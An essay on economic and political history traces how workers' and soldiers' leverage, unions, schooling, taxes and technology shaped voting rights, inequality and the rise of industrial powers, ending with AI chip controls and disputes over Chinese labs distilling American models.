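Mitchell's argument explains less about who could vote in Britain, because many miners had the vote by 1885, before they formed a national federation in 1889. In 1912 about a million miners went on strike, and Parliament passed a minimum-wage law for the mines within weeks. Coal gave miners influence over what Parliament did after many of them could already vote. Governments also learned to prepare for strikes. Before the General Strike of 1926, British ministers stockpiled coal and recruited volunteers to drive lorries and trains. The General Strike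 ended after nine days, and the miners stayed out for months but lost.

### Mass armies

Before railways, a large army had to find much of its food on the land it marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. With railways, a state could field up to 10% of its population. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studies thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies became much larger after 1859, the year France first used railways on a large scale in war, and smaller after about 1970, when guided missiles began to make huge armies less useful. The paper finds little sign of a similar jump after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with creating the mass army.

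A state that conscripts so many people may have to give them something in return. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, who argue that elites provided public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a national identity so that people would agree to fight. Elites could do all three without giving soldiers the vote.

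*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examines whether conscription led rulers to extend the vote. If rulers grant the vote in exchange for military service, they should extend it during wars, when conscripts are risking their lives. If they grant it because they fear armed men coming home, they should extend it just after wars, along with other democratic reforms. The study examined 47 extensions of the vote to more men and found that conscription made them more likely, but only in wartime. Conscription had no clear effect on votes for women or on other steps towards democracy.

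This is the best evidence that rulers granted political rights because they needed their people rather than because they feared them. But it covers only 47 events, and wars change many other things at once.

### Elites with reasons of their own

Some elites may have gained from a wider vote even without a threat. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of the British elite wanted politicians to stop buying support with favours and start providing public services. Suppose a politician has £1,000 to spend. With 100 voters, he can give a bare majority of 51 nearly £20 each. With 10,000 voters, he can give a majority only about 20p each, so he would win more support by building a sewer worth £1 to everyone. Wealthy residents who wanted sewers more than favours might therefore vote to enlarge the electorate.

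The theory fits growing cities, where disease could spread from poor districts to rich ones. It is less convincing for national reforms when wealthy people expected those reforms to raise their taxes. In the 1860s Lord Elcho, a leading opponent of reform, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

Beliefs about fairness also changed. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this did much to win poor men the vote, because Enlightenment arguments for equal rights were well known across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden democratised about a hundred years later. This is a good reason to doubt that the arguments persuaded elites, but a weaker reason to doubt that they persuaded excluded people, since a movement for the vote needs members who believe they are entitled to it.

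### Germany and the Soviet Union

Imperial Germany had the strongest socialist party in Europe, but its parliament couldn't choose the government. Otto von Bismarck gave all men a vote for the national parliament, first in the North German Confederation in 1867 and then across the empire in 1871. *Global Struggle for Suffrage Expansion* reports that some historians think he wanted the rural population's support for the crown. Prussia, the largest state, kept a system for its own elections that gave richer men's votes more weight. In the 1880s Bismarck introduced health insurance, accident insurance and pensions, partly to draw workers away from socialism.

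Acemoglu and Robinson treat Germany as a case in which workers could threaten revolt so often that transfers were enough to prevent it. But nobody first measured how often German and British workers could have revolted and then checked what each group received, so the theory can explain either outcome. Germany also needed millions of workers and conscripts after 1914, and in 1917 the Kaiser promised to reform Prussia's voting system after the war. The Prussian parliament had still not agreed to equal votes when the army collapsed and revolution broke out in November 1918.

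The industrialising Soviet Union is harder for the leverage view to explain. The number of wage earners more than doubled between 1928 and 1937, and the state later conscripted tens of millions of soldiers to fight Germany, yet nobody gained a real choice at elections. Labour shortages did give individual workers some bargaining power, so managers tolerated absences and found ways to pay more. But the Communist Party controlled the unions, the secret police arrested organisers, and from 1940 a worker could go to prison for leaving a job without permission.

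After troops shot strikers at Novocherkassk in 1962, Soviet leaders feared workers enough to keep the official prices of basic foods almost unchanged for decades, but they gave workers no political rights. People whose work is needed have leverage only if they can withhold it together, and a government with enough loyal police can prevent that.

### Votes for women and Sweden's late reform

Women mostly won the vote without threatening revolution. *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) finds that about 44% of countries enfranchised women gradually, after some men already had the vote, while a colonial power or conqueror imposed the change in 28%. Teele argues that in the gradual cases, reform came when a party in a competitive system expected to gain women's votes and a strong suffrage movement could help deliver them. Quebec's Liberals changed their position in 1939 for this reason, and Chile's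 conservatives expected Catholic women to support them. Across 32 countries, the leaders in office when women won the vote were split almost evenly between left, centre and right. Przeworski also attributes women's suffrage to electoral considerations.

Wartime work is a weaker explanation for why women gained the vote. Women worked in factories in both France and Britain during the First World War, but Britain gave some women the vote in 1918, while France waited until the end of the Second World War. Party competition is also an incomplete explanation, because parties compete for votes only once enough people can vote. Pressure from working-class men may have created the electoral politics that later gave parties a reason to seek women's votes.

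Sweden is the best example of several causes working together. In the 1890s only 24% of its adult men could vote for the lower house of parliament, the lowest share in Western Europe. Votes in local elections were weighted by taxes paid, and in about fifty rural municipalities a single person or company had a majority of the votes. Parliament agreed to wider male suffrage in 1907 and full democracy in 1918.

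*The Evolution of Popular Politics in Nineteenth Century Sweden* (Bengtsson 2021) uses about 2,700 newspaper articles to trace public meetings between 1866 and 1900. Farmers who wanted broader voting rights dominated the early meetings, and urban workers joined in large numbers from the 1880s. Middle-class and working-class people could campaign together because both were largely excluded from voting. The act of 1832 had made such an alliance harder in Britain. Sweden extended conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun".

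The timing of Sweden's final step to full democracy suggests that Conservatives feared revolution. The upper house had blocked the change, and Conservatives gave way only after revolution broke out in Germany in November 1918 and Swedish workers held mass protests. But those workers already had parties, unions and decades of practice at political meetings. Ideas and organisation made their demand for democracy hard to ignore, and the threat of revolution influenced when Conservatives accepted it.

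### How much the need for people explains

Pressure from excluded people explains much of when working-class men got the vote, but rulers' need for their work or military service was only part of that pressure. The clearest evidence of need comes from wartime conscription and a few successful general strikes. The Swing rioters, by contrast, frightened rulers even though machines were making their work less valuable. Electoral competition better explains why women, who were about half of those eventually enfranchised, gained the vote. The need for people therefore probably explains less than half of democratisation directly, though it may have helped start the electoral competition that explains much of the rest.

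The American South suggests that rulers' need for people's labour was neither enough to make them share power nor always necessary. Between 1890 and 1908, southern states took the vote from most Black men while white planters still depended on Black workers to pick cotton. By the time the Voting Rights Act restored it in 1965, machines picked most of the crop and planters needed fewer workers. Black Southerners won through protest, lawsuits and support from northern voters, and their leverage came from people outside the South who could overrule its rulers.

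Voting rights also survived the decline of two of the groups that had used their leverage most effectively. Britain employed more than a million coal miners in 1920 and almost none a century later, and most rich democracies have ended mass conscription. None of these countries took the vote away from former miners or from men who no longer served. This suggests that rights can outlast the original reason for granting them. But it is only limited evidence of what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone. The economy still depended on other workers, and a government that tried to abolish elections would still have needed soldiers and police willing to enforce the decision.

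## Unions, taxes, schooling and war

Around 1910 the richest 1% of households owned between 50% and 70% of private wealth in the main Western economies. By the 1970s they owned 20–30%, according to *Wealth and History* (Waldenström, 2021). Incomes also became more equal over roughly the same period. Economists and historians have credited unions, schooling, taxes and war, but these often came together, so their effects are hard to separate. Between 1935 and 1945 the United States gave most private-sector workers a legal right to organise, raised its top income tax rate to 94% and put 16 million people in the armed forces.

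### Legal unions

Britain took about 75 years to make unions safe to join. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to act together for higher pay. Parliament repealed them in 1824 but passed a narrower law the next year, after a wave of strikes. Workers could now bargain over wages, but could go to prison for "molesting" or "obstructing" anyone while doing so. Under the Master and Servant law, leaving a job before the contract ended was also a crime.

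The Second Reform Act gave many urban workers the vote in 1867, and Parliament soon changed the union laws. An act of 1871 protected union funds, and two acts of 1875 allowed peaceful picketing and ended most criminal penalties for breaking a work contract. A Liberal government passed the 1871 act and a Conservative one passed the 1875 acts, which suggests that both parties wanted the new voters. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in a 2013 article that after 1875, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted the most workers, so the old law had probably held pay down. But British wealth was still extremely concentrated in 1910.

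In the United States, the Wagner Act of 1935 required employers to bargain with a union if a majority of their workers chose one. The act excluded farm and domestic workers. The Supreme Court upheld it five to four in 1937. During the Second World War, the National War Labor Board promoted unions in factories with defence contracts.

The Census Bureau did not ask Americans about union membership until 1973, when unions were already declining. To cover earlier years, *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) uses more than 500 surveys, mostly Gallup polls, with about 980,000 responses from 1936 to 1986. Households with a union member had 10–20% more income than similar households without one, and the difference was larger for people with less schooling. When unions were at their strongest, their members were also less educated than other workers,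 so unions were raising the pay of many people who would otherwise have earned little.

Farber and colleagues used several methods to estimate the effect of unions on inequality, which they measured with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one household receives all the income. Union membership rose by about 12 percentage points between 1936 and 1968, then fell by about the same amount by 2014.

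| Method | Share of the 1936–68 fall in inequality that unions explain | Share of the 1968–2014 rise that their decline explains |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing union households with similar non-union households | 23–24% | 10% |
| Comparing years for the whole country | 35% | 21% |
| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |

The household method leaves out effects on other workers, such as raises employers give to keep unions out. The national method could include the effects of anything else that changed in the same years, and Farber and colleagues treat its estimate as an upper bound.

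Unions might also have grown in places where incomes were becoming more equal anyway, so Farber and colleagues used two federal policies that affected some states more than others. They counted the workers who joined unions through the Wagner Act's procedures and large recognition strikes in 1935–38, and the value of each state's defence contracts in 1940–45. Workers in the most affected states had been striking more than those elsewhere since at least 1914, but those strikes had mostly failed. Membership rose sharply only when the federal government sided with the unions. They estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points in membership cut the top tenth's share of a state's income by 6.2 points and raised labour's share by 3.3 points.

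Defence contracts could have reduced inequality even without stronger unions, by creating jobs for less skilled workers. The Korean War is a good test of this because largely the same states got the contracts, but this time the government attached no pro-union conditions. These contracts had no relationship with either union membership or inequality.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 6.2-point estimate is about twice the one from the national comparison, which was supposed to be an upper bound. Farber and colleagues suggest that unions had an unusually large effect in these years because they were organising the biggest employers, such as General Motors and US Steel. Studies of workplaces where a union narrowly won or lost a vote have found little effect on wages. Farber and colleagues reply that a close vote is a sign that workers expected little from the union,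 which is reasonable but hard to prove.

This is some of the best evidence for the institutions view, although leverage also mattered. The government needed uninterrupted war production, and union leaders had promised not to strike.

### The race between schooling and technology

New technology often makes employers want more educated workers. If schools produce those workers faster than demand for them grows, their pay advantage shrinks. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, argue that this happened in the United States for much of the twentieth century. They give a key role to the high school movement, which began around 1910 and relied mainly on local taxes. About 9% of young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did by 1940. College graduates earned roughly 90% more than high school graduates in 1915 and 48% more in 1980. By 2005 the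 gap was back above 80%.

The argument fits in a short formula:

growth of the pay gap = (growth of demand for graduates − growth of their supply) ÷ σ

Demand and supply for college graduates are measured relative to those for high school graduates, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, which Goldin and Katz put at about 1.6. From 1960 to 1980 the supply of college graduates grew by about 3.8% a year and the pay gap hardly changed, so demand must also have grown by about 3.8% a year. From 1980 to 2005 supply grew by only 2% a year and the pay gap grew by about 0.8% a year, so demand grew by about 3.3% a year (2 + 1.6 × 0.8), slightly less than before. On this account, the gap widened after 1980 because the supply of college graduates grew more slowly, not because computers made demand grow faster.

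The framework's weak point is that nobody observes demand directly, so the formula attributes to demand whatever supply can't explain, including any effect of unions or minimum wages. Goldin and Katz themselves say that institutions were important in the 1940s and late 1970s. In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) say the framework needs additions to explain recent decades, in which the rewards for the highest levels of education have grown faster than those for other levels. The framework also concerns gaps between education groups and explains little about company owners.

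Sweden shows that incomes could become more equal before most people had much schooling. *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation* (Bengtsson, Molinder and Prado, 2026) reports that in 1930 only about 2% of the Swedish workforce had finished upper secondary school and 1% had a degree. The top tenth's share of income had already been falling for decades. Still, the scarcity of education made some professionals rich. *What Happened to the Incomes of the Rich during the Great Levelling?* (Bengtsson and Molinder, 2025) finds that in 1909 the median doctor in two wealthy parts of greater Stockholm had an income 10.5 times the national average. By 1950 this had fallen to 5.1 times, probably in part because education had spread.

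### Did it take a war?

The historian Walter Scheidel thinks that peaceful policies have never reduced inequality much by themselves. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), he names four forces that did: wars of mass mobilisation, revolutions, state collapse and plagues. Plagues made labour scarce, so wages rose and rents fell. The world wars destroyed property and brought high taxes, inflation and government control of business. Scheidel says they also encouraged the growth of unions, voting rights and welfare states, so he counts much of the peaceful fall in inequality after 1945 as a delayed effect of violence.

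Wartime destruction now looks less important than it once did. Waldenström reviews newer estimates that put private wealth in Europe before 1914 at about five years of national income, similar to the United States. Economists used to put it at six to eight years and think that the wars wiped out much of it. In Britain, much of the apparent collapse in wealth between 1913 and 1920 may come from a switch between two data sources.

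A bigger problem for Scheidel is that wealth also became less concentrated in countries that did not fight. He answers that the wars and the fear of communism changed policy in neutral countries too. This is plausible for the 1940s, but it can't explain anything that happened before 1914. Bengtsson and colleagues used about 232,000 Swedish tax returns to estimate that the top tenth's share of income fell from 54% in 1870 to 48% in 1900, and then to 37% in 1950. About a third of the fall came before 1900. The early figures are less reliable because the tax did not cover dividends until after 1910, so they could leave out some of the income of the rich as dividends grew.

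Roberto Iacono, in a review of Scheidel's book for the LSE, cites two other cases of peaceful levelling, Finland between 1850 and 1900 and Norway between 1892 and 1914. Norway is the better example because Finland went through both war and famine in that period. British and French fleets attacked its coast in 1854–55, during the Crimean War, and a famine in 1866–68 killed about 8% of its people, mostly through disease. Iacono also accepts that peaceful levelling has been much rarer than violent levelling.

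Much of the Swedish change came from people leaving badly paid farm work. Farm labourers made up more than a fifth of the workforce in 1870 and less than a tenth in 1940. The share of unpaid family helpers, mainly farmers' wives and grown children, fell from about 20% to 5%. Machines reduced the need for farm workers, while factories and offices offered better-paid jobs. This supports the diffusion view, although Bengtsson and colleagues describe how inequality fell without claiming to identify the underlying cause. They suggest that strong unions, and governments that wanted fewer and larger farms, made the process more equal in Sweden than elsewhere.

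Bengtsson and Molinder studied the top of the income distribution, using data on 21,055 taxpayers in the two Stockholm districts. Executives, owners and people living off investments earned about 15 times the national average in the early 1900s and 6 times in 1950. Bengtsson and Molinder see a steady decline with no obvious connection to the world wars, but their data cover only 1909, 1915, 1927, 1935 and 1950. The group's advantage fell from 1915 to 1927 and from 1935 to 1950, which both include war years, and was about the same in 1935 as in 1927. The fall between 1909 and 1915 supports their view better, because most of that period was peaceful.

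Scheidel's claim that only violence produces large reductions in inequality is too strong. A weaker claim, that the wars made the twentieth-century fall in inequality larger and faster in the countries that fought, is much easier to defend.

### Taxes on the rich

War may also have mattered because it made high progressive taxes politically possible. Progressive taxes, which take a larger share from richer people, existed before 1914, but the rates were low. Prussia's income tax of 1891 had a top rate of only 4%, and Britain's death duties of 1894 had a top rate of 8%. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918.

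*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass warfare did more to bring about these taxes than democracy did. If the state forces poor men to risk their lives while rich men profit from war contracts, it seems fair to make the rich pay more. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* contrasts this with the more familiar argument that the rich should pay more because they can afford to, which people could make equally well in peacetime.

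Scheve and Stasavage also examined inheritance taxes in 19 countries over two centuries and again found that mass warfare mattered more than democracy, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Juliana Londoño Vélez found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served led to large increases in top income tax rates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). The need for soldiers gave ordinary people leverage, but *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020), which studied up to 18 countries, found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

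In principle, the taxes should then have shrunk the largest fortunes, though whether they did is a separate question. Suppose a family has a fortune of $1 million, earns 5% on it each year and spends 2% of the fortune. With a 7% tax on its income, the fortune grows by 2.65% a year and reaches about $2.19 million after 30 years. With a 50% tax, it grows by 0.5% a year and reaches $1.16 million. If an inheritance tax then takes half, the heirs start with $580,000. A high tax therefore works mainly by stopping fortunes from growing back, and takes decades to have its full effect.

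Switzerland fits this explanation. It stayed out of both wars and kept taxes on the rich low, and Dell, Piketty and Saez found in *Income and Wealth Concentration in Switzerland Over the 20th Century* (2005) that its top shares of income and wealth were strikingly flat through the century. But Sweden also stayed out of the wars, and its incomes became much more equal before it built a strongly progressive tax system in the 1940s. Two countries can't settle the matter, especially as Switzerland also has unusually low home ownership.

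Waldenström's alternative explanation centers on home ownership. Housing and pension savings have grown from about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 to around three-quarters now, and ordinary households own much of both. If the richest 1% own 60 of 100 units of wealth, and everyone else's wealth grows from 40 to 140, the top share falls to 30% without the rich losing anything. Waldenström therefore considers taxes and wars secondary. He also notes that high taxes on wages made it harder for ordinary people to save.

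This account convincingly explains where the new wealth was, but not the whole fall in the share held by the rich. If their fortunes had grown as quickly as everyone else's savings, that share would have stayed at 60%. Taxes may be one reason their fortunes grew more slowly. The best causal evidence comes from Denmark after the great levelling. It sharply cut its wealth tax in 1989 and abolished it in 1997, and Katrine Jakobsen and three co-authors found in 2020 that the tax had clearly slowed the growth of fortunes, most of all among the very wealthy.

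### How long did it take?

The table compares the arrival of each technology with the first law that checked its owners and the first measured fall in inequality.

| Technology | First commercial use | First effective law | Delay | Wealth concentration starts to fall | Delay from first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and factories, Britain | 1776 | 1833 | 57 years | 1920s | About 145 years |
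| Railroads, United States | 1830 | 1871 | 41 years | 1929 | 99 years |
| Electricity, United States | 1882 | 1907 | 25 years | 1929 | 47 years |
| Computing, United States | 1951 | 1956 | 5 years | Already falling in 1951, but rising since 1978 | None |

The dates involve some judgement. First use means the first Watt engines at work, the first regular American passenger trains, Edison's New York station and the first delivery of a UNIVAC computer. A law counts only if it gave officials or courts some practical power over the owners. The Factory Act of 1833 counts because it created inspectors, while hardly anyone enforced the acts of 1802 and 1819. For railroads the date is that of Illinois's first Granger laws, and for electricity it is that of the first state commissions in New York and Wisconsin. Computing had no law of its own, so its date is that of an antitrust settlement that made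 IBM sell its machines as well as rent them.

Inequality here means the richest 1%'s share of household wealth. Waldenström dates its fall in Western countries from the 1920s, and Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman date its fall in the United States from 1929. A different measure would give different delays, since Swedish incomes were already becoming more equal in the nineteenth century.

The delay before the first law seems to shrink with each technology, but this depends on what one counts as the first law. Britain passed an act in 1844 that made railways run cheap daily trains for poorer passengers, only 14 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. But the US federal government had no effective control over railroad rates until 1906, 76 years after the first American trains. Quick action on computing was possible because Congress had already passed the antitrust law in 1890.

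The last column is even less useful for prediction because wealth concentration fell only once, in the mid-twentieth century. Electricity has a shorter delay than steam mainly because it arrived later. These dates are not evidence that a technology itself determines when its gains spread.

### Which policies have the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for legal support for unions. Four different methods show that American unions reduced income inequality, and the Korean War comparison makes it unlikely that war production was the cause. Unions probably explain between a seventh and a third of the mid-century fall in inequality.

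Mass schooling comes second as a cause of the mid-century levelling. The American pay gap followed the supply of educated workers quite closely for most of a century, but the evidence is mainly a correlation over time, and the formula attributes whatever supply doesn't explain to demand. Progressive taxation comes third. There is good evidence that mass war raised taxes on the rich, and some modern evidence that such taxes slow the growth of large fortunes, but much less evidence of how far they reduced inequality between 1910 and 1980. Policies that helped people leave poor farms or buy homes may have mattered as much as any of these, but hardly anyone has measured their effects separately.

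Unions, schooling and the move from farms to factories all worked through what people earned from work. The spread of home ownership and pensions also depended on those earnings, because most households saved out of their wages and needed steady pay to get a mortgage. Progressive taxes are the main exception, since a government can tax profits and fortunes whether or not anyone needs workers. But governments raised those taxes most sharply when they needed millions of people to fight.

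## Which countries gained power

In 1750 China and South Asia produced about 57% of the world's manufactured goods, almost all of them by hand. By 1900 they produced about 8%, while Europe and the United States produced 86%. Historians call this widening gap between countries the Great Divergence. Unions, schools and taxes later spread the gains from industry within rich countries, but they did not help Indian weavers whose customers had switched to Lancashire cloth.

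### Bairoch's estimates

These figures come from the Swiss economic historian Paul Bairoch. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives them up to 1900.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| South Asia | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Japan | 3.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
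| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |

By 1913 Bairoch had Germany slightly ahead of Britain, at 14.8% to 13.6%, and the United States at 32%.

China's large share in 1750 mostly reflects its large population. Bairoch also estimated manufacturing per head, setting Britain in 1900 at 100. On this index, which appears in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, Britain scored 10 in 1750, China 8 and India 7. In 1913 the United States scored 126 and Britain 115, roughly fifty times the scores of China (3) and India (2).

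The early figures are rough because nobody recorded how much cloth Indian and Chinese families made at home, so any estimate depends on guesses about population and consumption. The Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* gives Britain 31.8% of world manufacturing in 1870, well above Bairoch's highest figure. It leaves only 11% for Asia and everywhere else outside Europe and North America, so it presumably omits much of the work done by hand. Both sources give nearly the same share for Britain in 1913. The change in shares is therefore well established, but the fall in output per head in India and China is less certain.

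A large share of manufacturing did not guarantee power. China probably still made far more goods than Britain when it lost the First Opium War in 1842.

### Steamships, railways and cables

Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) argues that new technology made conquest cheap. Europeans had wanted Asian trade and territory for centuries, but sailing warships could not easily fight their way up a river. In 1842 British steamers towed a fleet up the Yangtze to the Grand Canal, which supplied Beijing with grain, and China agreed to peace within weeks.

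Railways then helped Britain hold and exploit what it had conquered. India had about 25,000 miles of track by 1900. Trains carried troops inland and cotton to the ports, and Indian taxpayers guaranteed British investors a return of about 5% a year on the early lines. But a country that kept its independence could buy modern equipment too. In 1896 Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa with imported rifles, some of them from Italy.

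Britain's telegraph network was a chokepoint, because other people's traffic had to pass through it and Britain could close it. British firms built, laid and ran almost all the early long-distance cables, according to Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves*. Technics History's *Britain's Steam Empire* (2023) explains that laying them required steamships, which, unlike sailing ships, could hold their course and speed in any wind. In 1896 British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable ships. Britain also had colonies where cables could come ashore, and it dominated the trade in gutta-percha, the tree gum that insulated them.

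During the Boer War, Britain censored telegrams that passed through Aden, including those of French and German officials in Africa. In August 1914 it cut Germany's undersea cables. Reddy, in an essay comparing the cable network with AI, notes that German messages then had to travel by routes that Britain could monitor or block. In 1917 British codebreakers intercepted a German offer of an alliance to Mexico, which helped bring the United States into the First World War.

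Britain's advantage in submarine telegraph cables lasted about fifty years. American, German and French firms began to compete on the North Atlantic after the 1880s, but elsewhere one British group stayed dominant until the 1920s, as Headrick and Griset (2001) describe in *Submarine Telegraph Cables*. Shortwave radio and the Depression then almost bankrupted the cable companies. Rivals escaped British control of the cables mainly by adopting a different technology, and Britain's use of that control in wartime had given them a strong reason to look for one.

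### How Britain's industrial lead leaked

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods at home. From 1719 it was a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and by the 1780s Parliament had banned the export of most textile machinery. Parliament lifted the restrictions on skilled workers in 1824 and the last ban on machinery exports in 1843.

Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 after memorizing the design of Arkwright's machines. By the end of 1790 he was running a mill in Rhode Island, nineteen years after Arkwright started his first water-powered one. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills around 1811 and then built a power loom in Massachusetts with the help of a skilled mechanic. Britain's export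 and emigration bans may have slowed such copying, but customs officers could not detect designs that travellers had memorized.

After 1843 British firms sold textile machinery to almost anyone, and mills in Bombay and Osaka bought similar machines from the same Lancashire company. But owning the machines was not enough for a country to catch up. Gregory Clark found in a 1987 article that one New England cotton worker in 1910 did as much work as nearly six Indian, Chinese or Japanese workers. He attributed the difference to local culture. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the next thirty years, when Japanese mills improved quickly and Indian mills mostly did not.

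Politics explains some of the difference between Japan and India. In 1896 India's British rulers taxed cloth from Indian mills at 3.5%, the same rate as the duty on imported cloth, so that the duty wouldn't protect the mills. Germany and the United States used tariffs to protect their industries. Tariffs can't be the whole explanation, because treaties with Western powers kept Japan from fully controlling its own until 1911. Japan's government could still hire foreign engineers, found an engineering college and send almost every child to primary school, while in India only about 6% of people could read in 1911.

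India's railways had the same weakness. They spread across the country, but much of the skill behind them stayed in Britain. Until independence in 1947, India imported about 12,000 locomotives from Britain and built only about 700.

Japan had barely begun to catch up by the First World War, when its share of world manufacturing was still lower than in 1750.

### Ding's case for adoption over invention

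Copying explains how other countries came close to Britain, but not why the United States overtook it so decisively. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's explanation, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), is that the largest and most lasting gains in power come from using a general-purpose technology throughout the economy. An older theory holds that a country gains power by dominating a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton or chemicals. Such widespread use takes decades and many ordinary engineers, so Ding puts most weight on the education and training that produce them, which he calls skill infrastructure.

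Ding told ChinaTalk, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that he thinks the gradual spread of iron machinery through the economy mattered more for Britain than cotton. Evening lectures at mechanics' institutes helped train the people who built and maintained the machines. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. Ding also tests the theory on computerisation in a larger group of countries.

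India in 1900 fits his emphasis on skills, although his book is about great powers. A country can use a technology widely and gain little power from it if foreigners do the engineering.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's theory and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory can't identify a general-purpose technology in advance and that it leaves out politics, since widespread adoption creates losers who may try to stop it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask for a clearer account of which institutions work, so that a country's training isn't labeled good just because the technology spread there. Ding accepts that the form of training has varied, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says its function has stayed the same. That only partly answers the objection, since with so few historical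 cases it is easy to find a suitable institution afterwards.

David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan's total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, higher than China's roughly 65% now. His figures show that Japan was a serious challenger, but they don't rule out Kang's explanation. With half as many people, Japan would have needed about twice America's output per person to match its total, and it had reached about 85%.

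### A second divergence?

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence but gives no firm answer. The studies it reviews predict that AI will raise output by about 1% to more than 45%. The White House repeated the comparison in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026).

The United States has a large lead in private AI investment. American companies attracted $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, though the Chinese government was expected to spend about $56 billion on AI the following year. In May 2025 the United States had about 74% of the AI computing capacity in a dataset that covered only 10–20% of the world's total. The paper also promotes the Trump administration's policies, which could bias it toward emphasizing American strengths.

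Ding's argument implies that countries should be compared by their use of AI rather than their investment in it. Use is much more widely spread. The United States accounted for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and Israel and Singapore used Anthropic's Claude more per person than any other country. When he wrote his book, Ding thought the United States was better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy. If he was right, the reason is its skills training and software industry more than its having built the best model first.

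### Chips and copied answers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024 and later relaxed them in part. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy the next month. The council reported in January 2026 that developers had trained almost all Chinese models on American hardware.

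Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close. Since 2023, they have trailed American models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to the research group Epoch AI. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi-K3 ranked third on one independent index in July. But open-weight models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even an eight-month gap is much shorter than Slater's nineteen years, but AI also improves much faster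 than spinning machines did.

American officials attribute part of China's progress to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the firms saved time and money by extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process). China's embassy had called a similar White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

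The number of copied tokens is a poor measure of how much the Chinese firms gained, because a small number of well-chosen examples can teach a model a lot. Fifteen billion tokens would be about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But DeepSeek greatly improved several smaller models by training them on only about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model.

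Distillation is also hard to ban outright, because companies use it on their own models. Google makes its cheaper Flash models this way, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the US Senate (Toner, 2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the American plan to counter distillation by rivals will worry Chinese labs much. A developer can block suspicious accounts, but it has to show its model's answers to paying customers, some of whom may be working for a rival.

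### What followers could and couldn't copy

In both periods, knowledge was the easier part of catching up. Slater carried a machine's design across the Atlantic, and AI developers can read published methods, hire a rival's staff or collect a model's answers. But copying mostly brings a follower close to the leader. The United States went further by developing its own production methods and training people to use them.

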